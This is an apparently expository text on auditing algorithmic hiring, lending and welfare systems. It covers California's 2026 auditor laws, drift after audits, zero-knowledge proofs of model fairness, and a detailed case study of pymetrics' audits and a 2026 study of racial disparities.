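Another proposal is to make auditors liable for careless or false reports. US securities law already lets investors sue accountants who certified false figures in the documents a company files before selling shares. Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, so it does not fine auditors for careless work. Liability would encourage auditors to check the client's data, but it might also lead them to make only narrow claims that nobody could prove wrong.

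Accreditation would set minimum standards for who may call themselves an auditor. California took a step in this direction with two laws in September 2026. One of them, the California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct "covered" audits, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit that a vendor commissions only for its advertising may therefore fall outside the law.

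Registered auditors may not examine their own work or have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, held a job with the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. But reasonable pay from the client does not count as a conflict by itself, so a developer can still choose and pay its auditor. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they take part in the audit.

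The auditor's report must describe the scope, the results and the limitations, including any important gaps in the auditor's access. A reader could use it to answer several questions that New York's summaries do not answer. However, AB 1405 does not require the auditor to give the report to anyone but the client, and it does not require anyone to publish it. Members of the public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

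The California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026) adds a scheme that is voluntary for developers. By 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating some auditors as "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to write a favourable report, but auditors may still have an incentive to please a company so that it hires them again. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards future audit requirements.

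Legislators also had to decide how far an audit should protect a developer in court. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers of certified models a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version would have required courts to presume that these developers had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from an AI system.

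## Checking that the system in use is the one examined

An audit report describes one version of a system on one set of cases. A lender can pass a careful audit in January and, without cheating, refuse people in June by a rule the auditor never saw. The lender may have retrained the model, as Rotterdam did every year, or moved the cut-off. It may be getting different applicants, or its staff may have started filling in the files differently.

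Moving the cut-off can change the result even if every weight in the model stays the same. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the auditor finds that 50 percent of men and 45 percent of women pass, an impact ratio of 0.9. Later the lender has less money to lend and raises the cut-off until only 5 percent of men pass. About 3.8 percent of women then pass, and the ratio drops to 0.77.

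A change in who applies can have a similar effect. Suppose a hiring model that does not use applicants' sex as an input passes 80 percent of people with unbroken careers and 40 percent of people who have had a career break. At the time of the audit, 20 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women have had a break, so the model passes 72 percent of men and 68 percent of women, a ratio of 0.94. The employer then advertises to parents returning to work, and the share of women with a break rises to 60 percent. The model still passes 72 percent of men but now passes only 56 percent of women, a ratio of 0.78, so the audit's figure would mislead an applicant who relied on it.

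Staff can change a model's inputs without changing the model. Rotterdam's system registered only whether a caseworker had written a comment. If a manager had told caseworkers to comment on every file, that input would have become the same for everyone and the scores would have changed.

Recalculating the figures regularly can reveal a change, but small employers would be slow to notice one. An employer with 40 male and 40 female applicants a month would need almost ten months of data to detect a gap between selection rates of 50 and 40 percent, and the model might change again in that time.

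### Amsterdam's pilot

France's benefits agency, whose old scoring code outsiders could read, confirmed to reporters that it had never audited its model for bias (Lighthouse Reports, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). Amsterdam was much more careful with Smart Check, a tool it worked on from 2021 to help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. City officials told reporters in 2023 that they were building a "fair" algorithm (Lighthouse Reports, *The Limits of Ethical AI*). The Dutch government's register of public-sector algorithms lists three assessments for the tool, covering data protection, human rights and ethics (Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*).

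When tests during development showed bias, the city revised the model and then tried Smart Check on live applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the reporting project. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025), republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that the pilot found the system "still not fair and effective". The register gives September 2023 as the end date.

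There are two general reasons to expect a system to do worse in live use than in development. A developer who revises a model until a gap disappears has partly fitted it to the test data, so some of the improvement may be luck. Fraud records also cover the people an agency chose to investigate, while a live system assesses everyone who applies.

Amsterdam deserves credit for running the pilot and acting on the result. If the city had stopped testing once it was satisfied with the revised model, it could have published an honest report of its development tests and then used a system that treated women worse. The city later responded to a public records request by releasing several versions of the model and data on how the model had evaluated real applicants. That is far more than most operators release, and it let reporters examine the live results.

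A pilot shows the operator how its model behaves, but an outsider also needs to know which model the operator is running. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the links between cryptography and AI, reports that organisations fairly often claim to run one program while running, or being suspected of running, another. A private lender is unlikely to publish its model so that applicants can check which one it uses, but cryptography offers a way to check while keeping the model secret.

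### Fixing the model in advance

The developer starts by committing to the model. In a simple version, it joins the model file to a long random string and publishes a hash of the result. If anyone later needs to check the file, the developer reveals both the file and the string, and the checker recalculates the hash and compares it with the published one.

A commitment has to be binding, meaning that the developer cannot feasibly find a second model that gives the same hash. It also has to be hiding, meaning that the hash reveals nothing about the model, and this is why the random string is included. Suppose a lender's scorecard has ten weights, each with one of 20 possible values. Without the random string, a rival with fast computers could hash the roughly 10 trillion possible scorecards one by one until it found a match.

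The committed file has to include everything that affects the outcome, such as the cut-off and any rule that adjusts scores. Otherwise the lender could keep the weights and raise the cut-off, as in the example above. The commitment also has to be public, so that the lender cannot show one hash to the auditor and another to its applicants. But a commitment on its own shows only that the developer had fixed some model by a certain date, and that model could be terrible.

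### Proving something about a hidden model

The next step is a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model has a stated property. A small puzzle illustrates how someone can prove something about a file without showing it.

Suppose a woman claims to have coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, and wants to convince a man without showing him the colouring. She randomly swaps the three colours, for instance turning every red country blue, and covers each country with a card. He picks any border, and she uncovers the two countries on either side. If they differ, she covers them again, reshuffles the colours, and he picks another border. Each time he sees only two different colours in random order, so he learns nothing about the rest of the map. If her colouring is wrong somewhere on a map with 20 borders, each round has at least a 5 percent chance of exposing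 it, and her chance of passing 200 rounds is at most 0.95²⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 28,000.

In the 1980s, computer scientists showed that any statement a computer can quickly check, given the secret, can be translated into a puzzle of this kind. Modern systems, which are much faster, turn the model's calculation into equations between polynomials and test the equations at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so if the checker chooses from about 2⁶⁴ points, a false equation almost never passes.

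In a good proof system, an honest developer can always convince the checker, a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of convincing the checker of a false statement, and the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true. The statement might be that the committed model's approval rates for men and women differ by less than 5 percentage points on a given file of applicants.

### Proving each decision

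Finally, the developer has to show that the model produced the decisions. When an applicant submits her details, the lender returns its decision with a proof that the committed model produced it from those details. Her computer checks the proof against the published commitment. A lender that has switched models cannot produce a valid proof.

| Step | What it establishes | What she still has to trust |
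| --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment | The lender had fixed one model by that date | That the file includes the cut-off and any adjustments |
| Proof of a property | The fixed model has the property on the stated data | Whoever chose the data |
| Proof of a decision | The fixed model turned these details into this result | That the details are correct, and that the lender acted on the result |

She no longer has to trust the lender about which model it used, or an auditor to have kept the model secret, but she does have to trust the cryptography and the people who programmed it. The proofs also don't show whether the inputs are true. Allen and colleagues note that cryptographic tools can show that a program fetched data from a particular website, but not that the data was correct. If a credit bureau has confused her with a neighbour who defaulted, the lender can wrongly refuse her and still give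 her a valid proof.

Much of this is unnecessary if the developer will show the model to someone. A regulator could keep a copy of the examined model and use it to rerun a sample of the decisions that applicants send in. A secure area inside a computer chip, called a trusted execution environment, can also certify which program it ran while keeping the program hidden. This avoids most of the extra computation, but everyone has to trust the chip and its maker.

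### What the proofs cost

Three published systems prove different things: Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi's *OATH* (2024), Zhang, Dong and colleagues' *FAIRZK* (2025) and Liang, Guo and colleagues' *zkLLMPoT* (2026).

| System | What it proves | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OATH | The gap in approval rates is below a limit, first on test data and later on real decisions | For logistic regression, 10 to 157 seconds for the certificate, 0.2 seconds per decision and about 83 minutes per audit |
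| FairZK | An upper bound on the gap between two groups, calculated from the weights and summary statistics | 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters |
| zkLLMPoT | The value of a measure the auditor chose, on texts the auditor chose | 131 seconds for a language model with 13 billion parameters, for the operations covered |

OATH comes closest to checking a system in use. Proving every decision separately would be slow, so OATH postpones most of the work. According to Franzese and colleagues, an earlier system took about four minutes per decision for a network with only 130 parameters. In OATH, the applicant signs her details, the lender signs its decision, and she sends the auditor a hash of both. The hash hides her details but prevents the lender from altering the record later. If the records conflict, the signatures show who is lying.

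At the audit, the lender proves that the gap across all the recorded decisions is below the limit. The auditor then picks a random sample from each group, and the lender proves for each sampled case that the record is genuine and that the committed model made the decision. Suppose the lender wants to understate the gap by ε. The gap is the difference between two approval rates, so at least one of the rates has to be off by ε/2, which means that the lender has to falsify at least that share of one group's records. If the auditor samples ν records from each group, then

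chance of catching the lender ≥ 1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

With 3,800 records from each group, a lender that understates the gap by one percentage point has about a 5 in a billion chance of escaping detection. If it understates the gap by a quarter of a point, the chance is about 0.9 percent.

This is strong evidence about the overall gap but much weaker evidence about any one applicant. Suppose a lender decides 100,000 cases, half from each of two groups, and a manager overrides the model for ten people in one group. The sample covers 7.6 percent of that group's cases, so the audit has about a 45 percent chance of missing all ten. The scheme also assumes that the lender, the applicants and the auditor do not collude, nobody invents applicants, and applicants give true details. Decisions drop out of the audit if the applicants, or software acting for them, never send the hashes.

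OATH also has a legal problem. To get its certificate, the lender sets a separate cut-off for each group. This is a standard technique in research on fair machine learning, but it treats people differently because of a protected trait. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly forbidden employers to use different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests. An employer could use the cryptography with a single cut-off, but it would need another way to bring the gap below the limit.

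### A proof that says too little

FairZK is fast because it doesn't run the model on anyone. For logistic regression, it relies on this inequality:

gap ≤ L × |w · δ| + 2L × (|w| · Δ)

Here w is the list of weights, δ lists the differences between the two groups' average inputs, and Δ lists the furthest anyone's inputs lie from their group's average. L is 0.25, the steepest slope of the logistic curve. The summary statistics can come from a census or a private dataset. For neural networks, the system applies a similar inequality layer by layer.

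Suppose a model has a single input with a weight of 2. The groups' averages differ by 0.1, and nobody is more than 0.5 from their group's average. The first term is 0.25 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the second is 2 × 0.25 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the proof limits the gap to at most 0.55. Almost all of this comes from the second term, which depends on how far individuals are from their group's average and would be just as large if the groups had identical averages. With a few more inputs like this one, the bound would exceed 1 and would not rule out any possible gap, since a gap can never be larger than 1.

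This happened with all 18 models for which Zhang and colleagues report the bound. One logistic regression trained on census records had a gap of 0.048 and a bound of 1.17. A neural network trained on German credit records had a gap of 0.087 and a bound of about 2,022. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are loose and suggest using them as scores to compare models of the same design. Within each set of three models, the fairer model got the lower score, but the differences between scores could be misleading. Two networks trained on the census records scored 57.0 and 54.8, although the first had a gap of 0.095 and the second only 0.007.

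The inequality also concerns average scores. As with the hiring model trained without data on sex, a cut-off can turn a modest difference in average scores into a large difference in decisions. A lender could therefore advertise a FairZK proof truthfully, but the number it proved would not limit how unequally the lender treats people. FairZK is still impressively fast. Its largest proof took under six minutes on one core of a laptop, and checking it took 16 seconds. Someone who finds a tighter inequality could reuse much of the method.

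### Proofs about language models

zkLLMPoT handles much larger models because it proves a single evaluation of the finished model and ignores how the developer trained it. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the model's average loss on a set of texts. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor picks the texts, and the developer proves the value of the measure on them.

To measure fairness, Liang and colleagues suggest comparing the model's loss on two sets of texts, one about each group. This would show whether the model predicts both sets equally well. An employer that uses the model to screen résumés would need a measure based on screening decisions, which the design also allows.

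The 131 seconds is an estimate for one text of 512 tokens, roughly the length of a short résumé. Liang and colleagues timed the model's main operations separately on a data-centre GPU, using artificial inputs, estimated some of the times from smaller measurements, and added everything up. If the time grew in proportion to the number of résumés, testing 1,000 would take about 36 hours. Committing to the model takes a little over two minutes per billion parameters, or about half an hour for 13 billion, but the developer does this only once for each version. The auditor can check a proof in under half a second.

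Proofs are already practical for the logistic regressions and small networks common in credit scoring. An employer using a language model could plausibly use them for an occasional audit, but proving every screening decision would add minutes of computing to each one.

### From the test cases to the population

A proof about a test set covers only that test set. If a lender proves that its model's approval rates for men and women differ by 2 percentage points on 1,000 particular files, the gap may still be different among the people who actually apply. If the developer is honest and the files are a random sample of applicants, the two gaps differ only by sampling error, which an auditor can calculate, but a dishonest developer's test result may be a poor guide to the gap among real applicants.

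*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined nine published schemes and found that six were at least partly vulnerable to a developer whose model passes the audit but lacks the certified property in use. The proofs were valid, but they certified less than a reader would naturally take from the certificate.

The remedy that Luck and colleagues propose depends on doing things in the right order:

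1. The developer commits to the finished model.
2. The auditor draws a fresh random sample of cases from the population and only then shows it to the developer.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes the test on that sample.

The developer fixed the model before seeing the cases, so it could not have prepared the model for them. The sample is independent of the model and its training data, so ordinary statistics apply however the developer built the model. The auditor doesn't need to see the training data or work out whether the developer was honest.

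Luck and colleagues also prove how much a pass is worth. Suppose the largest acceptable gap in approval rates is t, and the auditor allows a margin δ for sampling error in each group's rate. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the rate in a random sample of n people differs from the true rate by δ or more with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nδ²). If both groups' rates are within δ of the truth, the measured gap is within 2δ of the true gap. The auditor therefore passes the model if the measured gap is at most t + 2δ. A model with a true gap of t or less should then pass, and a model with a true gap above t + 4δ should fail. The chance of error in either case is at most

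4e^(−2nδ²)

where n is the size of the smaller group in the sample.

With a limit of 5 percentage points and a margin of 2, the auditor needs about 10,400 people in the smaller group to keep the chance of error at or below 0.1 percent. Models with a gap of up to 5 points will almost certainly pass, and those with a gap above 13 points will almost certainly fail. Models with gaps in between could pass or fail. Halving the margin lowers the upper figure from 13 points to 9 but raises the number of people needed to about 41,500. These sample sizes are large partly because the inequality holds for any selection rates and the permitted chance of error is so small. Even so, few employers could supply that many fresh applicants from a minority group.

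The audit sample also has to be unfamiliar to the developer. If the developer learns much about it during the audit, the auditor cannot safely reuse it for the next version, so a lender that retrains every year needs a new sample every year. Researchers usually have only public benchmark datasets, which are unsuitable because developers can see them too.

Someone independent has to collect that sample. The lender has the best data on its own applicants, but the guarantee no longer holds if the lender chooses the cases. A regulator could take applications directly from applicants or require several lenders to submit them. Franzese and colleagues point out that collecting data is expensive for an auditor and gives a dishonest auditor a chance to rig the test. The auditor needs only applications to measure approval rates, but would also need repayment outcomes to measure error rates.

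zkLLMPoT follows the right order, but its guarantee covers only the texts the auditor picks. Extending it to a population would require a calculation like the one above. In OATH, the developer may choose the data for the first certificate, which is a weakness, but the later audit uses the decisions that real applicants received. That audit would also pick up a change in who applies, because it measures the gap among the people who applied during the period. A certificate based on a fresh sample describes the population on the day the auditor drew it, and it ages like any other audit.

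A pilot like Amsterdam's can apply the same principle without cryptography. If the operator does not change the model while new cases come in, those cases are fresh. But the pilot will convince outsiders only if they trust the operator to have kept the model unchanged and reported the results honestly. The cryptographic commitment and proofs are meant to replace that trust.

### What no proof supplies

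Someone still has to choose what to prove. The lender in the earlier two-district example could prove that its refusals were equally precise in both districts without mentioning that it refused good payers more than twice as often in one as in the other. An outsider could calculate that disparity if the model were public, but when the model is secret, outsiders learn only what the developer has agreed to prove. It therefore matters even more that a regulator or court, rather than the developer, chooses the measures.

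A proof also doesn't cover what people do with the model's output. Smart Check was meant to help staff decide whom to investigate, so the final choice was theirs. Suppose a city's model flags 100 women and 100 men out of equal numbers of applicants, and the city proves that the committed model produced every flag. Caseworkers then investigate 90 of the women and 60 of the men. All 200 proofs are valid, but women are 1.5 times as likely as men to be investigated. An auditor could discover this only by comparing the flags with the caseworkers' records of whom they investigated.

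## A worked case: the pymetrics hiring models

Few hiring vendors have let outsiders see as much of their work as pymetrics, a US company that screens job applicants with online games. It passed an audit in 2020, when a university team read its code, and another in 2023, when an audit firm reviewed its results. In 2026, researchers published an analysis of four years of its recommendations. They found 82 jobs for which its models had recommended Black applicants less than 80 percent as often as applicants from the racial group with the highest recommendation rate.

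### How pymetrics builds a model

Applicants play 12 or 16 games that are supposed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and altruism. pymetrics converts each person's play into numbers, and a model built for the employer and role turns them into a score. If the person applies within 330 days for another job that pymetrics screens, pymetrics reuses the game results.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe three groups of players whose results go into building and testing each model:

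| Group | Who is in it | What pymetrics uses it for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In group | Usually 50 to 100 of the employer's best staff in the role | Examples of a good fit |
| Out group | Earlier players, sampled to resemble likely applicants | Examples to compare with the staff |
| Bias group | Usually more than 10,000 earlier players who stated their sex and race, in equal proportions | Testing for adverse impact |

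The model is a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two sets of examples. It learns to tell the employer's best staff from other players, so it can pick up any bias in how the employer hired and promoted them. pymetrics' answer to this problem is to test every model before anyone uses it:

1. It trains candidate models on different combinations of game results.
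2. It runs each candidate on the bias group and divides the lowest group's pass rate by the highest group's.
3. It rejects candidates with a ratio below 0.8 and picks the most accurate of the rest.
4. If no candidate is good enough, it works with the employer to choose different staff as examples, or gives up.

The final model has to pass at both standard cut-offs, the 50th percentile for "recommended" and the 70th for "highly recommended". In its white paper *Removing Bias from Talent Decisions with Artificial Intelligence*, pymetrics claims to debias every algorithm and to comply with the four-fifths rule. It also says it keeps checking models after launch, because the results depend on who applies.

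### The 2020 audit

In the summer of 2020, a team from Northeastern University led by Christo Wilson checked whether pymetrics' code did what the company claimed. The company paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and the auditors received all the money before they delivered their findings. They could publish bad results, but first had to give pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. They did not tell the company which tests they planned. Wilson published the contract and the budget on a web page, *Algorithm Audits*, along with an agreement not to work for pymetrics' competitors.

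In their own report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues explain that they took payment because few researchers or journalists could afford to do audits if people trusted only unpaid ones. pymetrics employees later co-wrote the 2021 paper but, according to the auditors, did not alter the results.

pymetrics gave the auditors its source code, a blank copy of the notebook its data scientists fill in when they build a model, and seven completed notebooks. Five of the seven were a random sample of recent projects, drawn by pymetrics. Only one came with the data used to train and test its model, and the auditors spent most of their time on that one. They asked five questions:

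| Question | What the auditors did | What they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Read the code | Yes, for two sexes and five racial groups |
| Do the models use race or sex as an input? | Read the code and checked the data | No, pymetrics uses them only for testing |
| Can an employer get a biased model approved by supplying rigged data? | Invented staff data, for example with too many white men | Not in their tests: the program either found a model that passed or stopped |
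| Can a careless or malicious data scientist release a biased model? | Studied the release procedure | The software does not prevent it, but a second data scientist reviews the work and a checklist of over 100 questions |
| Does filling in missing game results distort the test? | Repeated the test with seven ways of filling the gaps | Black players had more missing results, but the method made little difference |

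In the last test, the model met the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile. This suggests it might have failed the rule for an employer that wanted only the top tenth of applicants.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, and that its process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". That wording is stronger than their evidence supports. They had data for only one of the company's finished models, and a model counted as conforming if it passed on the bias group, regardless of who later applied for the job.

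The auditors reported what they had left out. They had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of race and sex. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance, how pymetrics customised models for particular employers, or its yearly checks on models in use. They assumed that the code and data they received were genuine, although they watched a data scientist train and release a model with the same code.

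The auditors' main doubt was about the bias group, which contains only people who had played the games for earlier employers and had chosen to state their race and sex. An internal pymetrics study suggested that willingness to answer did not depend on race or sex, but the auditors could not establish whether the group resembled the applicants for any particular job. They considered the yearly checks a reasonable safeguard against this problem, so they were relying partly on a procedure they had not audited.

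### The 2023 audit

The next audit did use results from real applicants. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), written for New York City's Local Law 144, covers the models that employers with a presence in the city used in 2022. The models recommended 55.4 percent of white applicants and 50.7 percent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.915. BABL AI gave pymetrics an overall "PASS" but stated that it had not certified the model as free of bias.

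pymetrics had run the tests itself. BABL AI reviewed documents, interviewed staff and inspected samples of the data. The figures combine all the jobs and employers, and leave out 200,486 applicants whose sex and race were unknown. The tables also contradict each other. One lists 197,821 men in total, but another, which breaks applicants down by sex and race, lists 237,416. The labels for men and women may have been swapped in one of them. This would not change the ratio for Black applicants, but it is an error that a reader can find by adding up one column.

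### The 2026 study

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. pymetrics provided the data voluntarily. It could ask the researchers to remove confidential information before publication, but could not veto their findings.

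Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers then examined each position separately, excluding positions with fewer than 30 applicants who stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

The researchers could test 772 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants, and 136 met both conditions. To account for the number of tests, they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limited the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5 percent. That left 82 positions, or 10.6 percent of those tested, of which about four could still be false alarms.

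Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications to these positions, or 25.9 percent of all their applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, describes this as 26 percent of Black applicants, but the paper's figure for applicants is 30.7 percent, counting everyone who applied to at least one such position. The share of applications is much larger than the share of positions partly because some positions attract far more people than others. The larger samples for those positions probably also made them more likely to be flagged.

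Bommasani and colleagues calculate that the models would have recommended 11,513 more of these 39,986 applications if Black applicants had done as well as the most successful racial group in each position. That is an average gap of about 29 percentage points. It probably overstates the true gap somewhat, because the researchers chose positions where the measured gap was large.

| Group | Positions with adverse impact, as a share of those tested | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
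| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Black women | 8.5% | 43.8% |
| Black men | 9.7% | 35.4% |

The last two rows compare each group with the most successful combination of race and sex, a kind of comparison the 2020 audit excluded. When candidates were compared by sex alone, only 1.75 percent of positions had adverse impact on women.

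Race was missing for about 60 percent of applicants. The survey question about race was optional, and employers could prevent pymetrics from asking it. In 2020 the company had told its auditors that more than 75 percent of players completed the survey, but that figure may have covered only the people who were asked. Bommasani and colleagues expect the missing data to make their counts too low, because they could not test positions where few people had stated their race. But the measured gap in any one position could be too large or too small if the people who stated their race differed from those who did not.

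Many of the applicants were also outside the United States. Only 16 percent listed the United States as their country, more than half listed no country, and the most common city was London. The study applies a US standard to all 82 positions, though US law may not cover some of them.

Because the data included applications by the same people to different employers, the researchers could also study repeated rejection. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, about 4 percent were not recommended for any of them, more than would be expected if each decision were independent. An audit of a single employer could not have found this pattern, though it is not necessarily discrimination in the legal sense.

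Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The US radio programme Marketplace could not reach pymetrics either.

### Why pooling hid the gaps

A vendor's overall ratio can look good even when the ratio for every job is bad. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs, and 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for each job.

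| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job 1 | 600 of 1,000 | 420 of 1,000 | 0.70, against B |
| Job 2 | 400 of 1,000 | 560 of 1,000 | 0.71, against A |
| Pooled | 1,000 of 2,000 | 980 of 2,000 | 0.98, against B |

Both jobs fall below the four-fifths threshold, but the gaps favor different groups and almost cancel out when the jobs are combined. Members of group B who apply for job 1 are still at a disadvantage.

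In general, a group's pooled selection rate is

pooled rate = sum over all jobs of (share of the group's applications that go to the job × the group's selection rate for the job)

The pooled ratio therefore depends on where people apply as well as on how the models treat them, and it can also show a gap between groups when no single job has one. Suppose job 1 selects 60 percent of applicants from each group and job 2 selects 20 percent. If 80 percent of group A's applications and 20 percent of group B's go to job 1, the pooled selection rates are 52 and 28 percent, a ratio of 0.54, even though each job selects both groups at the same rate.

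In pymetrics' data, gaps in opposite directions cannot be the whole explanation, because only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants. The many positions with smaller gaps or none also diluted the gaps in others. The 11,513 missing recommendations equal 7.45 percent of all applications by Black applicants, and adding them would raise the pooled rate for Black applicants from 52.5 to about 60 percent, above the rate for white applicants. So where people applied, or small advantages for Black applicants in other positions, must have mattered too.

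Testing each position separately makes the samples smaller. More than half of the 1,746 positions had too few people to test for a gap affecting Black applicants. Another 690 had no significant gap, but that does not show they were fair.

pymetrics knew that positions should be examined separately. The testing procedure it gave the 2020 auditors began by selecting the data for one position and location, and ended by repeating the steps for every other one. If the company followed this procedure for models in use, it should have found many of the same gaps. The study does not establish whether it did, or whether it replaced any of the 82 models during the four years.

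### What each disclosure could have revealed

Nobody has published the complete files for any pymetrics model, so the following table is an inference from the auditors' descriptions.

| Evidence | What it could have revealed | Why it would not have revealed the gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Which staff served as examples, and how they played | The data do not include race or sex |
| Source code | That pymetrics tests each model, and that the software lets a data scientist skip the test | The code contains no applicants |
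| Seeds and random samples | Whether the disclosed data produced the model, and who was in the bias group | An exact copy of the model would have the same gaps |
| Trained model and bias group | The impact ratio among earlier players | Applicants for a particular job may differ from them |
| Pooled results | The average outcome across employers | Averages can hide gaps in single jobs |
| Results for each position | The gaps themselves | |

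The seed matters here mainly because it determines who is in the comparison groups. The starting weights make little difference in a support vector machine, as in logistic regression. But a developer could keep drawing new bias groups until a model passed. The notebooks recorded the samples, which would help an auditor check for this if the notebooks also recorded any discarded draws. The auditors did not report any such manipulation.

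### Do the studies conflict?

On their project page, Bommasani and colleagues write that earlier studies found little adverse impact because they looked at the vendor's data as a whole, and link to the 2020 audit. This is a fair criticism of BABL AI's figures and of an earlier analysis by pymetrics' own researchers, but not of the 2020 audit. Wilson's team did not pool applicants from different jobs; they checked whether the procedure for building a model worked as described, and tested one model on its bias group. The 2026 paper itself describes the audit accurately, as support for the claim that pymetrics constrained its models during training.

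Both sets of findings can therefore be true. A model can meet the four-fifths rule on a bias group and fail it among the people who apply. There are several possible reasons, and the published evidence does not show which of them applied to the 82 positions:

- The applicants may have differed from the bias group. A bank's Black applicants, for example, may play the games differently from Black applicants in general. This seems the most likely explanation for at least some positions, and it is the one the auditors worried about.
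- Luck may have helped some models to pass. With about 2,000 people from each racial group, a model with a true ratio of 0.79 could easily score 0.81. But this can hardly explain gaps that average 29 percentage points.
- An employer may have asked for a customised model or a different test, which the audit did not cover.
- pymetrics may have built some models before it adopted the procedure that the auditors saw, or may not have followed it every time.

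pymetrics' owner could narrow this down if it still has the models and the bias groups. For each of the 82 positions, an outside auditor could run the model on its original bias group and on the real applicants. If it passed on the first and failed on the second, the bias group was a poor guide to that job. If it failed on both, pymetrics should not have released it. The company was able to run old models for the researchers, who had it score a sample of applicants on 495 of them.

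Even that would not settle whether any of the gaps were unlawful. pymetrics could argue that its games are fairer than the alternatives. pymetrics reports in its white paper that résumé reviews select 74 applicants of colour for every 100 white applicants, though this too is an average over many jobs. Bommasani and colleagues could not determine whether a less discriminatory model was available, or how well the scores predicted performance. pymetrics showed the 2020 auditors some results from studies of its games, but only in confidence.
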